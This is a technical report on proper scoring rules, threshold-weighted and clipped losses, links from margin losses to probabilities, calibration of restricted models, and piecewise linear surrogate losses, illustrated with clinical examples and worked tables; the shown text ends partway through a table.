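A correct interval settles the decision at every threshold outside it, including thresholds that nobody listed. If η lies between 0.2 and 0.4, someone with a threshold of 0.1 should act and someone with a threshold of 0.5 should not. The interval does not settle the decision for someone with a threshold of 0.3. Elkan's bank had a threshold for refusing a payment that ranged from about 3.8% to 15.5% depending on the amount, so knowing only that η lies between 0 and 0.2 would not help it decide. Intervals also give only rough totals. Among a hundred patients whose η lies between 0.2 and 0.4,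 the expected number of cases could be from 20 to 40.

For the same reason, the target loss is proper but not strictly proper as a score for stated probabilities. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, forecasts of 0.21 and 0.39 always receive the same loss. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score would break such ties, because the sum would have some weight at every threshold.

*ECUAS$_n$* (2026) proves that such scores are proper. Given any table of costs for outcomes and decisions, a forecast's score is the cost of the decision that would be best if the forecast were true. By definition, the decision based on the true probabilities has the lowest expected cost, so no other forecast can have a lower expected score. The proof works for any number of classes and any set of decisions.

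### When the threshold is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the user knows the thresholds. Often, though, a developer must choose between models before knowing who will use them, or the users disagree about how bad each kind of error is. If the developer can describe the likely thresholds by a probability distribution, the average threshold loss over that distribution is a proper scoring rule, and the distribution is its threshold weight. The calculation is the same for one user with an unknown threshold as for many users with different thresholds.

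The whole distribution of thresholds matters, not just its average. If every clinic has a threshold of 0.4, a forecast of 0.45 for the patient whose risk is 0.3 leads them all to treat the patient by mistake. If half of the clinics have a threshold of 0.2 and half have 0.6, the average is still 0.4, but the error changes no clinic's decision.

The weight given to each threshold should also depend on the size of the two costs, because the threshold itself depends only on their ratio. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, compare a setting where errors on the two classes cost 10 and 1 with another where they cost 5 and 50. The costs total 11 in the first setting and 55 in the second, so if the two settings were equally common, the second setting's threshold should get five times the weight.

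Conversely, every strictly proper score for two outcomes corresponds to a weighting of thresholds. *Pandora's Regret* (2026), which concerns the order in which clinicians run tests, notes that this is not always true with more than two outcomes.

The Brier score corresponds to complete ignorance about the threshold, with 1% as likely as 50% or 99%. In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers criticised it because no clinician would consider most of those thresholds for a given treatment. They preferred decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each plausible threshold c. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives, minus c/(1−c) times the share who are false positives.

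Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept the criticism but keep the scoring rule. At any one threshold, they show, net benefit equals the share of positive cases minus the average threshold loss divided by 1−c, so the two rank models identically. What needs changing is the range of the average. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b, one can compute the average threshold loss by clipping, which means moving any number below a up to a and any number above b down to b:

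average threshold loss = [(y − clip(q))² − (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b−a)].

For example, let the range be 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast 0.3 and the outcome positive. The formula gives (0.7² − 0.6²)/0.4 = 0.325. Directly, half of the users have thresholds above 0.3 and miss the case, at an average cost of 0.65, which gives the same number. (Flores and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which does not affect how models compare.)

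The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability η lies within the range, only a forecast of η minimises the expected loss. If η lies below the range, any forecast at or below the lower end, a, does equally well. A forecaster therefore needs an exact probability only where decisions might depend on it, and elsewhere needs only to be on the correct side of the range. The score also requires only two numbers from a clinician, whereas the Beta weights of Buja and colleagues require a judgement about spread that Flores and colleagues think practitioners can't easily make. The drawback is that a threshold just outside the range gets no weight.

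Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Different authorities set the threshold for prescribing it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a public dataset of women undergoing mammography. Two came from earlier work, one with breast density as a feature and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, one in its ordinary form and one with an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the 2% model had the worst Brier score by a clear margin, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best clipped Brier score, 0.000545 against 0.000662, about 18% lower. Moderate changes to the bounds did not affect the order.

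This is a single dataset, and the other three models were practically tied on both scores, so in effect it compares one model aimed at the relevant thresholds with three that were not. Still, it shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking. Few researchers make this choice explicitly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, which assumes a threshold of 1/2, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss.

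### When the prevalence is uncertain

A hospital may know its costs but not how common the disease will be among its patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) fixes the cost ratio and averages over the prevalence, which is the share of patients with the disease. It assumes label shift, meaning that the prevalence differs between hospitals but the features of sick patients have the same distribution everywhere, and so do those of healthy patients. Under this assumption, one can use Bayes' rule to adjust a probability to a new prevalence, by multiplying its odds by the odds of the new prevalence and dividing by the odds of the old one.

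Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, or odds of 4 to 1, in a population where half the people have it, and the treatment threshold is 20%. If the prevalence were instead 1 in 17, or about 5.9%, the population odds of disease would be 1 to 16, so the patient's adjusted odds would be 1 to 4 and their probability 20%. The doctor should therefore treat this patient if the prevalence is above 5.9% and not if it is below. Every patient has such a switching point, and evaluating the model means finding how often the true prevalence falls on the wrong side of it.

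Experts supply a lower and an upper bound for the prevalence, and Flores and colleagues spread the weight evenly in log-odds between them. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 then has about half of its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. Apart from constants, a sick patient with switching point s contributes log(1−s) to the average net benefit and a healthy one contributes log s, with s clipped to the bounds. This is a log score with the switching point in place of a forecast. With bounds of 1% and 10%, the patient in the example would go untreated over about three quarters of the range, which counts against the model if the patient is sick.

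Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed averaging over costs and prevalence together. Flores and colleagues decided against this because the resulting formulas contain dilogarithms, an unfamiliar function, and because a joint distribution over the two is hard to interpret. Their own method relies heavily on assuming label shift, which is reasonable when a disease causes the features, as an infection causes a fever. The assumption is much less reasonable when the features help cause a later outcome, as with cholesterol readings and heart disease deaths in Wahba's example, and Flores and colleagues exclude such cases.

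Flores and colleagues apply the method to predictions of death in intensive care. The model ranked patients by risk more accurately among African American patients than among white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. A measure of ranking alone would not have shown the miscalibration. The public sample contains too few deaths among African American patients to support a general conclusion, and they present the analysis only as an illustration.

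### How users set the threshold

All of these averages assume that users act when the stated probability exceeds their cost c. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drop this assumption. They keep c uniformly distributed, with the two costs adding up to 2, and ask what the expected loss would be if users set their thresholds in other ways. Different ways lead to different well-known metrics:

- If users always act above 1/2, whatever their costs, the expected loss is the error rate.
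- If they pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, it is the mean absolute error.
- If they set the threshold equal to c, it is the Brier score.
- If they rank the cases and act on the top share 1−c, it is a linear function of the AUC. This is the area under the ROC curve, and equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

Given a forecast q, a user with a random threshold acts with probability q, which also shows why absolute error rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. The Brier score is never higher than the absolute error, and the difference is how much users reduce their loss by taking their costs into account. For a perfectly calibrated model, taking costs into account halves the expected loss.

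Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models on the same data, a naive Bayes model (A) and a decision tree (B).

| How users set the threshold | Metric | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To act on the top share 1−c | Linear in AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Which model is better depends on how people will turn its scores into decisions. Model B is better if they take the probabilities at face value, but Model A is better if they use only the ranking. Model A has the higher AUC (0.791, against 0.671 for B), but its probabilities are unreliable. Using only its ranking gives the lowest loss in the table.

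David Hand argued in 2009 that if users choose the best threshold for their costs, the AUC averages over a distribution of costs that depends on the model, so two models are evaluated under different cost distributions. Flores and colleagues repeat this objection in their critique of evaluation practice, and recommend the AUC only when a fixed budget of unknown size limits how many cases one can act on. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply that the AUC measures expected loss under a single cost distribution if users act on the highest-scoring fraction 1−c of cases.

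The reply is mathematically correct, but few doctors would follow such a rule. With c at 0.2, they would treat 80% of patients, however many were sick. If half the patients were sick, even a model that ranked every sick patient above every healthy one would have an expected loss of 1/12. If a model ranks well but its probabilities are miscalibrated, it is usually better to recalibrate it and then set the threshold to c. With perfect recalibration, the expected loss is never higher than under the ranking rule. With little data, the recalibration may be poor, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then recommend the AUC.

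## How a margin loss gives a probability, and when it does not

Proper scoring rules apply to stated probabilities, but most training algorithms minimise a margin loss, which applies to a score. For many margin losses, the ideal score still determines the conditional probability, through a formula that uses the slope of the loss.

### The slope formula

For a single case with conditional probability η and score f, the expected loss under a margin loss φ is, as before,

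ηφ(f) + (1−η)φ(−f).

If φ is differentiable, the slope of this expression in f is ηφ′(f) − (1−η)φ′(−f). At the minimum the slope is zero, so ηφ′(f) = (1−η)φ′(−f). Solving for η gives

η = φ′(−f) / [φ′(f) + φ′(−f)].

If the loss falls as the margin grows, neither slope is positive, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. If φ is also convex, raising f can only flatten the slope at f and steepen the slope at −f, so the ratio never falls. At f = 0 the two slopes are equal, so a score of zero always gives a probability of 1/2.

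For the logistic loss, φ′(z) = −1/(1+e^z). The two slopes in the denominator sum to −1, so η = 1/(1+e^(−f)), which is the link from the start of this report. The table also covers the exponential loss and the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1−z)².

| Loss | Slope φ′(z) | Link | Ideal score at η = 0.3 | Probability at score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/(1+e^z) | 1/(1+e^(−f)) | −0.85 | 62% |
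| Exponential | −e^(−z) | 1/(1+e^(−2f)) | −0.42 | 73% |
| Squared hinge | −2 max(0, 1−z) | (1+f)/2 for f from −1 to 1 | −0.40 | 75% |

To convert a score to a probability, one therefore needs to know which loss produced it. Applying the logistic link to the exponential-loss score of the patient at 30% gives 40%.

Different losses can also share a link. Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, writes the exponential loss as e^(−z/2), which doubles the ideal scores and makes the link exactly logistic. He shows that one can choose a symmetric link q(f) first and then build losses for it. The non-increasing, differentiable losses with that link are those whose slope is

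φ′(z) = −g(z) √[(1−q(z))/q(z)],

where g is any non-negative function with g(−z) = g(z). With the logistic link, a constant g of 1/2 gives e^(−z/2), while a g that shrinks as z moves away from zero in either direction gives the logistic loss. Both losses have a slope of −1/2 at z = 0. At a margin of −6, however, the slope is about −10 for the exponential loss and −1 for the logistic loss, so one mislabelled patient can distort an exponential fit far more.

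### Composite losses

Substituting the link into a margin loss turns it into a loss on probabilities. For the exponential loss, q = 1/(1+e^(−2f)) rearranges to e^(2f) = q/(1−q). The loss is e^(−f) = √((1−q)/q) for a positive outcome and e^f = √(q/(1−q)) for a negative one. This is the boosting loss in the earlier table of threshold weights. Differentiating both expressions gives the weight listed there, which is positive everywhere, so the loss is strictly proper. For the patient at 30%, the expected loss is 0.917 at q = 0.3, compared with 0.950 at q = 0.2 and 0.939 at q = 0.4. The same substitution in the squared hinge loss gives 4(1−q)² and 4q², which is four times the Brier score.

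Reid and Williamson call a loss of this kind a composite loss. It converts the score into a probability and then applies a second loss to that probability. If the second loss is proper, the whole is a proper composite loss. They follow statistical convention in using "link" for the map from probabilities to scores and "inverse link" for the map from scores to probabilities. They prove that a differentiable margin loss is a proper composite loss only with the link from the slope formula. The link must also be invertible, so that each probability corresponds to one score. The squared hinge loss meets this condition on scores from −1 to 1, the only scores it needs.

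The derivation does not depend on the symmetry of margin losses. If the loss is φ₁(f) for a positive outcome and φ₀(f) for a negative one, the formula becomes

η = φ₀′(f) / [φ₀′(f) − φ₁′(f)].

Splitting a loss into a scoring rule and a link separates two design choices. The threshold weight ω determines which errors in the probability cost most. The link determines the scale on which the model works, and together with ω it determines whether the loss is convex in the score. By the chain rule, the slope of the expected loss in f is

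(q−η) ω(q) q′(f).

If the link rises with the score, this derivative is never positive below q = η and never negative above it, so the expected loss for a single case has no misleading local minima. The sum of these losses over many cases can still have them unless each loss is convex.

With r = ω(q)q′(f), the slope of the loss is qr for a negative outcome and −(1−q)r for a positive one. The loss is convex if neither slope falls as the score rises, which means that qr never decreases and (1−q)r never increases. Reid and Williamson prove an equivalent condition that bounds how fast ω and the slope of the link can change.

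The Brier score with the logistic link fails this test. For a positive outcome, its slope is −2q(1−q)², which is about −0.30 at q = 1/3 but only −0.02 at q = 0.01. A model that gives a sick patient a 1% chance of disease therefore receives a much weaker correction than one that gives a 33% chance. The log loss with the same link has slope q−1, which is −0.99 at q = 0.01.

Buja and colleagues showed that every proper scoring rule with a positive threshold weight is convex under at least one link, the one they call canonical. Under this link, the score changes with q at the rate ω(q), so r = 1 and the slopes are q and q−1. The canonical score is the log-odds for the log loss and a linear function of q for the Brier score.

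### When only the side of a threshold matters

Hard classification requires much less of a loss than probability estimation does. At a score of zero, the slope of the expected margin loss is (2η−1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative, the expected loss falls as the score increases from zero when η is above 1/2, and as the score decreases from zero when η is below 1/2. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Its shape elsewhere does not affect whether the ideal score has the right sign.

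The loss must be differentiable at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−z) for positive margins and e^(−2z) for all other margins, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For a patient at 40% (η = 0.4), moving the score right from zero raises the expected loss at a rate of 2 − 3η = 0.8, and moving it left raises the loss at a rate of 3η − 1 = 0.2. The ideal score is therefore zero. The same is true for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, so the sign of the score cannot distinguish a patient at 40% from one at 60%.

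The same reasoning works for any threshold c. Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, considers two convex losses, φ₁ for positive outcomes and φ₀ for negative ones, both differentiable at zero. The slope of the expected loss at zero is ηφ₁′(0) + (1−η)φ₀′(0), which is linear in η. Scott proves that the ideal score is positive above c and negative below it exactly when φ₁′(0) is negative, φ₀′(0) is positive and

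cφ₁′(0) + (1−c)φ₀′(0) = 0.

The slope for positive outcomes must be (1−c)/c times as steep as the slope for negative ones. Any score s can serve as the cut-off instead of zero, because the scores can be shifted. The slope formula evaluated at s then gives the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, so that at the cut-off the loss for positive outcomes must be four times as steep as the loss for negative ones. One way to get this ratio is to multiply the logistic loss by 0.8 for positive outcomes and by 0.2 for negative ones, and keep the cut-off at zero. Another is to leave the loss unchanged and move the cut-off to log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, where the slope is −0.8 for positive outcomes and 0.2 for negative ones.

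Scott's condition also applies to the uneven losses that people had used as rules of thumb for unbalanced data. These have the form φ(f) for a positive outcome and βφ(−γf) for a negative one, where β changes the weight of negative cases and γ changes their margin. For a threshold c, the condition reduces to βγ = c/(1−c), so only the product matters. A threshold of 0.2 requires a product of 1/4. Setting both β and γ to 1/4 would give a product of 1/16 and a threshold of about 0.06.

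These results are consistent with viewing a scoring rule as a sum of threshold decisions. Reid and Williamson show that a differentiable proper loss recovers the decision at threshold c exactly when its weight at c is not zero. A loss is strictly proper exactly when it recovers the decision at every threshold.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, extend the slope condition to a case where the threshold varies from person to person. Their objective combines a penalty for errors with a measure of how unequally the classifier treats two demographic groups. When the aim is equal rates of positive decisions and the classifier does not have group membership as an input, the best rule compares η(x) with a threshold that depends on the probability that someone with features x belongs to each group. Training replaces both parts of the objective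 with surrogates, and Song and colleagues show that consistency depends on how the two surrogates interact. For instance, the hinge loss is twice as steep at zero as the logistic loss, so using the hinge loss for errors and the logistic loss for fairness would give fairness half its intended weight at the cut-off.

### Why the hinge loss gives no probability

The hinge loss, max(0, 1−z), has a slope of −1 for margins below 1 and 0 for margins above 1. If the score is between −1 and 1, then f and −f are both below 1, so the slope formula gives

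−1 / (−1 − 1) = 1/2.

Scores of 0.9 and −0.9 both give 1/2. The formula gives 1 for scores above 1 and 0 for scores below −1. It does not apply at 1 and −1, where the ideal scores lie, because the loss has no single slope there. The loss still satisfies the condition for labels, because it is differentiable at zero with a slope of −1. But moving the cut-off to another score between −1 and 1 does not change the threshold, so a threshold of 0.2 requires weighting the two classes.

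Converting the score f to a probability q = (1+f)/2 works for the squared hinge loss but not for the hinge loss. For scores between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is 2(1−q) for a positive outcome and 2q for a negative one. This is twice the absolute error, which is not proper, and minimizing it would give the patient at 30% a forecast of 0.

Reid and Williamson also examine a smooth version of the hinge loss, log(1+e^(a(1−z)))/a, which approaches the hinge loss as a grows. For every finite a, the slope formula gives a valid link. With a = 10, the ideal scores for patients at 30% and 5% are about −1.03 and −1.29. With a = 100, they are about −1.003 and −1.029. The probabilities can still be recovered in principle, but the gap between the scores shrinks in proportion to 1/a and soon becomes smaller than the error in any fitted score. To get probabilities from an SVM, people therefore fit a separate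 model to its scores, as in Platt scaling.

### What survives when the model is restricted

The slope formula describes the ideal score for each case separately, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give every x its own score. Real models are restricted, but many people have assumed that minimising a proper loss still yields calibrated forecasts. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, included this claim about logistic regression.

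*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single feature x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression must use a score that is linear in x, and the best one is about 1.45x. Its forecast rises from 19% at x = −1 to 81% at x = 1, but the true probability is 1/2 throughout that range, so events that it forecasts at 70% happen half the time.

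More data would not fix the miscalibration, because this is already the best fit to the whole population. The class does contain a calibrated model, the constant forecast of 1/2, but its expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the miscalibrated fit. The true probabilities would achieve 0.35.

Telgarsky, Dudík and Schapire (2015), in *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation*, study models whose scores are restricted to weighted sums of given functions, with smooth, strictly convex losses such as the logistic and exponential. They prove that as the expected loss approaches the lowest value possible within the class, the probabilities from the slope formula still converge to a single limit, even if the scores do not. For example, when a line separates the two classes perfectly, logistic scores grow without bound while the probabilities tend to 0 and 1. If the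 number of given functions is finite, minimising the loss on ever larger samples leads to the same limit.

But the limit depends on the loss. In the example with one feature, the exponential loss gives log-odds of about 1.80x, so the forecast at x = 1 is 86% instead of 81%. The exponential loss puts more of its weight on extreme thresholds, so its fit is closer to the truth where the true probability is 0 or 1 and further from it where the true probability is 1/2.

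Błasiok and colleagues relate calibration to post-processing, which replaces each forecast q with another value κ(q) without looking at x again. If a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no post-processing can lower the expected loss under a proper scoring rule, even if the forecasts are far from the true probabilities. If they are not, replacing each q with the actual frequency of the event among cases with that forecast lowers any strictly proper expected loss. Logistic regression is not calibrated in the example, where changing every forecast between 19% and 81% to 1/2, and the rest to 0 or 1, would recover the truth.

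They also prove an approximate version for the squared error. Let G be the largest reduction in expected loss from adding a correction h(q) to each forecast, where h may not change faster than q itself. Let S be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (y−q)h(q) over such functions h with values between −1 and 1. Then

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

If a forecaster always says 70% and the event happens 60% of the time, S is 0.1 and G is 0.01, so the lower bound holds with equality. A similar result holds for the log loss if the corrections apply to the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

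This suggests using model classes that already contain the post-processed version of each model. Decision trees have this property because post-processing a tree only relabels its leaves. More generally, suppose training minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, and post-processing raises the complexity by at most 1. If post-processing could cut the error by more than λ, the post-processed model would have a lower total, and training would have returned it instead. So G is at most λ, and S is at most √λ.

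That argument concerns the whole population. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves versions for finite samples with the ordinary squared penalty on a model's size. It applies them to kernel methods, which compute scores from a case's similarity to each training case. With one feature and the Laplace kernel, e^(−|x−x′|), the class contains its own post-processed versions. This fails for the Laplace kernel with more features and for the Gaussian kernel with any number of features, but a weaker bound still holds. With the penalty that minimises each bound, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data in the one-feature Laplace case and 64 times as much in the others.

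In the experiments, an extremely large penalty in kernel logistic regression also brought the calibration error close to zero, but only because it made every forecast equal to the overall rate of positive outcomes.

For neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues give a less rigorous, heuristic argument. They point out that a network with a few more layers can carry out simple post-processing, so post-processing should do little to reduce a well-trained network's loss on new cases. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were often badly calibrated.

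Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, test the idea on language models. They sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then among questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Next-word training does not optimize for this directly. But if those answers were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training loss by making them less likely, provided it could predict its own distribution of answers before it began to write.

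On four sets of questions, models that had only learned to predict text were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions often were not. Reinforcement learning in particular damaged calibration, as expected when training no longer minimises a proper loss. Calibration also broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model cannot easily predict, before it starts reasoning, which answer it will reach. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when none of the relevant corrections would lower its loss, but they only assume that training finds every correction that is easy to learn.

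## Why a piecewise linear loss finds the side of each threshold

For the hinge loss, the slope formula returns 1/2 for every score between −1 and 1, so the loss gives no probability estimate. For the same reason, minimising it identifies whether η is above or below 1/2. Piecewise linear losses with more segments do this for several thresholds at once.

For a score f between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

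η(1−f) + (1−η)(1+f) = 1 + (1−2η)f,

which is a straight line in f with slope 1−2η. Below −1 only positive outcomes have a loss, and the slope is −η. Above 1 only negative outcomes have one, and the slope is 1−η. For the patient at 30%, the three slopes are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The expected loss falls until the score reaches −1 and rises from there, so the best score is −1.

Raising η tilts all three pieces, but the lowest point stays at −1 until the middle piece becomes flat at η = 1/2. There, every score from −1 to 1 is equally good. Above 1/2, the lowest point is at +1. (There are also ties at the extremes, where any score of −1 or less is best if η = 0, and any score of +1 or more is best if η = 1.) The best score therefore jumps once as η goes from 0 to 1, at the threshold.

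### Segments and knots

Let φ₁(f) be the loss for a positive outcome and φ₀(f) the loss for a negative one. Both are convex and consist of straight segments, φ₁ never rises with the score, and φ₀ never falls. Mark every knot of either loss on the line of scores. Between two neighbouring marks, φ₁ falls at some constant rate a and φ₀ rises at some constant rate b, so the slope of the expected loss is

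(1−η)b − ηa = b − η(a+b).

The slope of the expected loss on this segment is negative when η is above b/(a+b) and positive when η is below it, so the whole segment corresponds to one threshold, c = b/(a+b). For the hinge loss, a and b are both 1 between the knots, so the threshold is 1/2.

Because the losses are convex, a can only shrink and b can only grow as the score increases, so the thresholds rise from one segment to the next. Suppose a knot has a threshold of 0.2 on its left and 0.4 on its right. For any η between 0.2 and 0.4, the expected loss falls along every segment to the left of the knot and rises along every segment to the right, so the knot is the best score. In general, a knot is the best score for an interval of probabilities, while the scores inside a segment are best only when η equals that segment's threshold.

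In *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, Bartlett and Tewari (2007) prove a more general version for margin losses that may also have curved parts. They assume the loss φ is classification-calibrated, stops falling at some finite margin and has finitely many kinks before that point. At a kink, the best score stays the same over an interval of η. On a stretch of scores where φ(f) and φ(−f) are both straight, a single value of η makes every score equally good. Where at least one of them curves, the best score changes continuously with η, and one can recover η from it.

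A single loss can estimate probabilities in the middle of the range and, at the ends, show only which side of a threshold they fall on. One of their examples adds one third of the squared hinge loss to two thirds of the hinge loss. Between −1 and 1, the slope of its expected loss is (2/3)(2 + f − 4η), so the best score is 4η − 2 when η is between 1/4 and 3/4. The patient at 30% has a best score of −0.8, and a patient at 40% has −0.4. Every patient below 25% has a best score of −1, and every patient above 75% has +1.

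Converting the score f to a probability with q = (2+f)/4 gives a constant threshold weight of 32/3 between 1/4 and 3/4 and zero elsewhere. Up to scale, this is the clipped Brier score of Flores and colleagues, so the blend of two hinge losses is a convex training loss for the same range of thresholds. A curved part of a loss spreads weight over a range of thresholds, a straight segment concentrates it on one, and a kink gives a range no weight.

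### Recovering the chosen thresholds and no others

Kimes and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a convex loss to find the side of each threshold c₁ < … < c_K. For each c_k there must be a cut-off score at which both losses are differentiable, φ₁ is falling, φ₀ is rising, and the slope formula gives c_k. This is Scott's condition for a single threshold, applied K times.

A loss that recovers a set of thresholds also recovers any subset of it, and the logistic loss recovers every threshold. Kimes and colleagues want a loss that recovers only the chosen thresholds, which they call minimally consistent.

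They build φ₁ as the maximum of zero and K falling lines, and φ₀ as the maximum of zero and K rising lines. Each threshold has one line in each loss. The result is minimally consistent under three conditions:

- **Order.** As the threshold rises, the falling lines never get steeper and the rising lines never get flatter.
- **Ratio.** For each threshold c_k, the rising line is c_k/(1−c_k) times as steep as the falling one, which makes b/(a+b) equal to c_k.
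- **Alignment.** Both losses switch from one threshold's line to the next at the same score. These shared knots are in increasing order, φ₀ leaves zero to the left of the first, and φ₁ reaches zero to the right of the last.

(Kimes and colleagues print the position of the last knot without its minus sign.)

Alignment, the least obvious of the three, means that φ₁ and φ₀ change slope at the same scores. In an example with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, φ₁ falls at a rate of 0.8 and then 0.6, and φ₀ rises at 0.2 and then 0.4. If both change slope at the same score, the only ratios are 0.2/(0.2+0.8) = 0.2 and 0.4/(0.4+0.6) = 0.4. If φ₁ changes first, it falls at 0.6 while φ₀ still rises at 0.2, which adds a ratio of 0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25. If φ₀ changes first, it rises at 0.4 while φ₁ still falls at 0.8, which adds a ratio of 0.4/(0.4+0.8) = 1/3. Either way, the added ratio is an extra threshold that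 splits the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 in two.

The same thing can happen to someone who modifies the hinge loss. Suppose a designer wants to penalise confident false alarms more heavily and adds a steeper line for negative outcomes:

φ₁(f) = max(0, 1−f) and φ₀(f) = max(0, 1+f, 1+2f).

The new line takes over at a score of 0, where φ₁ has no knot.

| Scores | φ₁ falls at | φ₀ rises at | Threshold |
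|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

For a patient at 60%, the expected loss falls at a rate of 0.2 to the left of zero and rises at the same rate to the right, so the best score is 0. Under the ordinary hinge loss, it would have been +1. Classifying by the sign of the score no longer works for patients between 50% and 67%. Moving the cut-off to −1/2 corrects their labels, but minimising the loss still gives patients at 60% and 70% different scores, which the designer had no reason to want.

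If the designer wanted thresholds at 1/2 and 2/3, this pair of losses would recover those thresholds and nothing else, even though only φ₀ has a knot at 0. The conditions of Kimes and colleagues are therefore sufficient but not necessary for minimal consistency.

### Building the loss from tangents

Many losses satisfy the conditions. Kimes and colleagues choose one by drawing tangent lines to the logistic loss, a method Grandvalet and colleagues used earlier for classifiers that may decline to answer. For a threshold c, they take the tangent at the score log(c/(1−c)), which the logistic link converts to c.

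At that score, the logistic loss for a positive outcome is −log c and its slope is −(1−c). The tangent is therefore

−log c − (1−c)[f − log(c/(1−c))] = h(c) − (1−c)f,

where h(c) = −c log c − (1−c) log(1−c). The corresponding tangent for a negative outcome is h(c) + cf. The shared intercept h(c) is the lowest achievable expected log loss for a case with η = c, also known as the entropy.

These lines meet all three conditions. The slopes are in the right order, and their ratio is c/(1−c). Alignment holds because at any score f, each threshold's line for negative outcomes is higher than its line for positive outcomes by f. Adding the same amount to every line doesn't change which one is highest, so both losses switch lines at the same scores.

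For thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the lines are as follows.

| Threshold | Intercept of both lines | Slope if positive | Slope if negative | Scores where these lines apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −2.502 to −0.863 |
| 0.4 | 0.673 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.863 to 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 to 1.683 |

The loss for negative outcomes starts to rise from zero at a score of f = −2.502, where 0.5004 + 0.2f = 0. The lines for 0.2 and 0.4 cross at f = −0.863, where 0.5004 − 0.8f = 0.6730 − 0.6f. The lines for 0.4 and 0.6 have the same intercept, so they cross at f = 0. The loss for positive outcomes reaches zero at f = 1.683, where 0.6730 − 0.4f = 0.

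On the segment for threshold c, the expected loss has slope (1−η)c − η(1−c) = c − η. For the patient at 30%, the slopes on the three segments are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Outside the segments, the slope is −0.24 on the left and 0.42 on the right. The slope changes from negative to positive at −0.863, so the expected loss is lowest there. The same score is best for every patient between 20% and 40%.

With a single threshold at 1/2, the construction gives a stretched and rescaled hinge loss with knots at −1.386 and 1.386. As more thresholds are added, the tangents approach the logistic loss. The same construction therefore covers the range from the SVM to logistic regression, which makes it convenient for comparing different sets of thresholds on the same data.

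The piecewise linear loss never exceeds the logistic loss, because a convex curve lies above its tangents. The two are almost equal near the tangent points. At a score of 0, the piecewise linear loss is 0.673 and the logistic loss is 0.693. For a sick patient with a score of −10, they are 8.5 and 10.0. Kimes and colleagues suggest that the slower growth may make the loss more robust to outliers. Any such benefit depends on the lowest threshold, c₁, because the steepest slope for positive outcomes is 1−c₁. If c₁ were 1%, that slope would be 0.99, almost the same as for the logistic loss.

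The training method must handle knots, where the loss has no single slope. With a squared penalty on the size of the model, the problem becomes a quadratic program with (K+1)n constraints for K thresholds and n training cases. Computing time grows almost with the cube of the number of constraints, so going from one threshold to three would take nearly eight times as long. Kimes and colleagues instead use subgradient descent, modelled on the SVM algorithm PEGASOS. At each step, a sick patient contributes a slope of size 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0, depending on the current score, and the algorithm adds these contributions to decide how to change the model. At a knot, the algorithm can use any slope between those on its two sides.

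### The surrogate as a sum of threshold losses

The following table gives the surrogate's values at its four knots, each of which is the best score for one interval.

| Interval containing η | Best score | Loss if positive | Loss if negative | Expected loss at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −2.502 | 2.502 | 0 | 0.751 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.863 | 1.191 | 0.328 | 0.587 |
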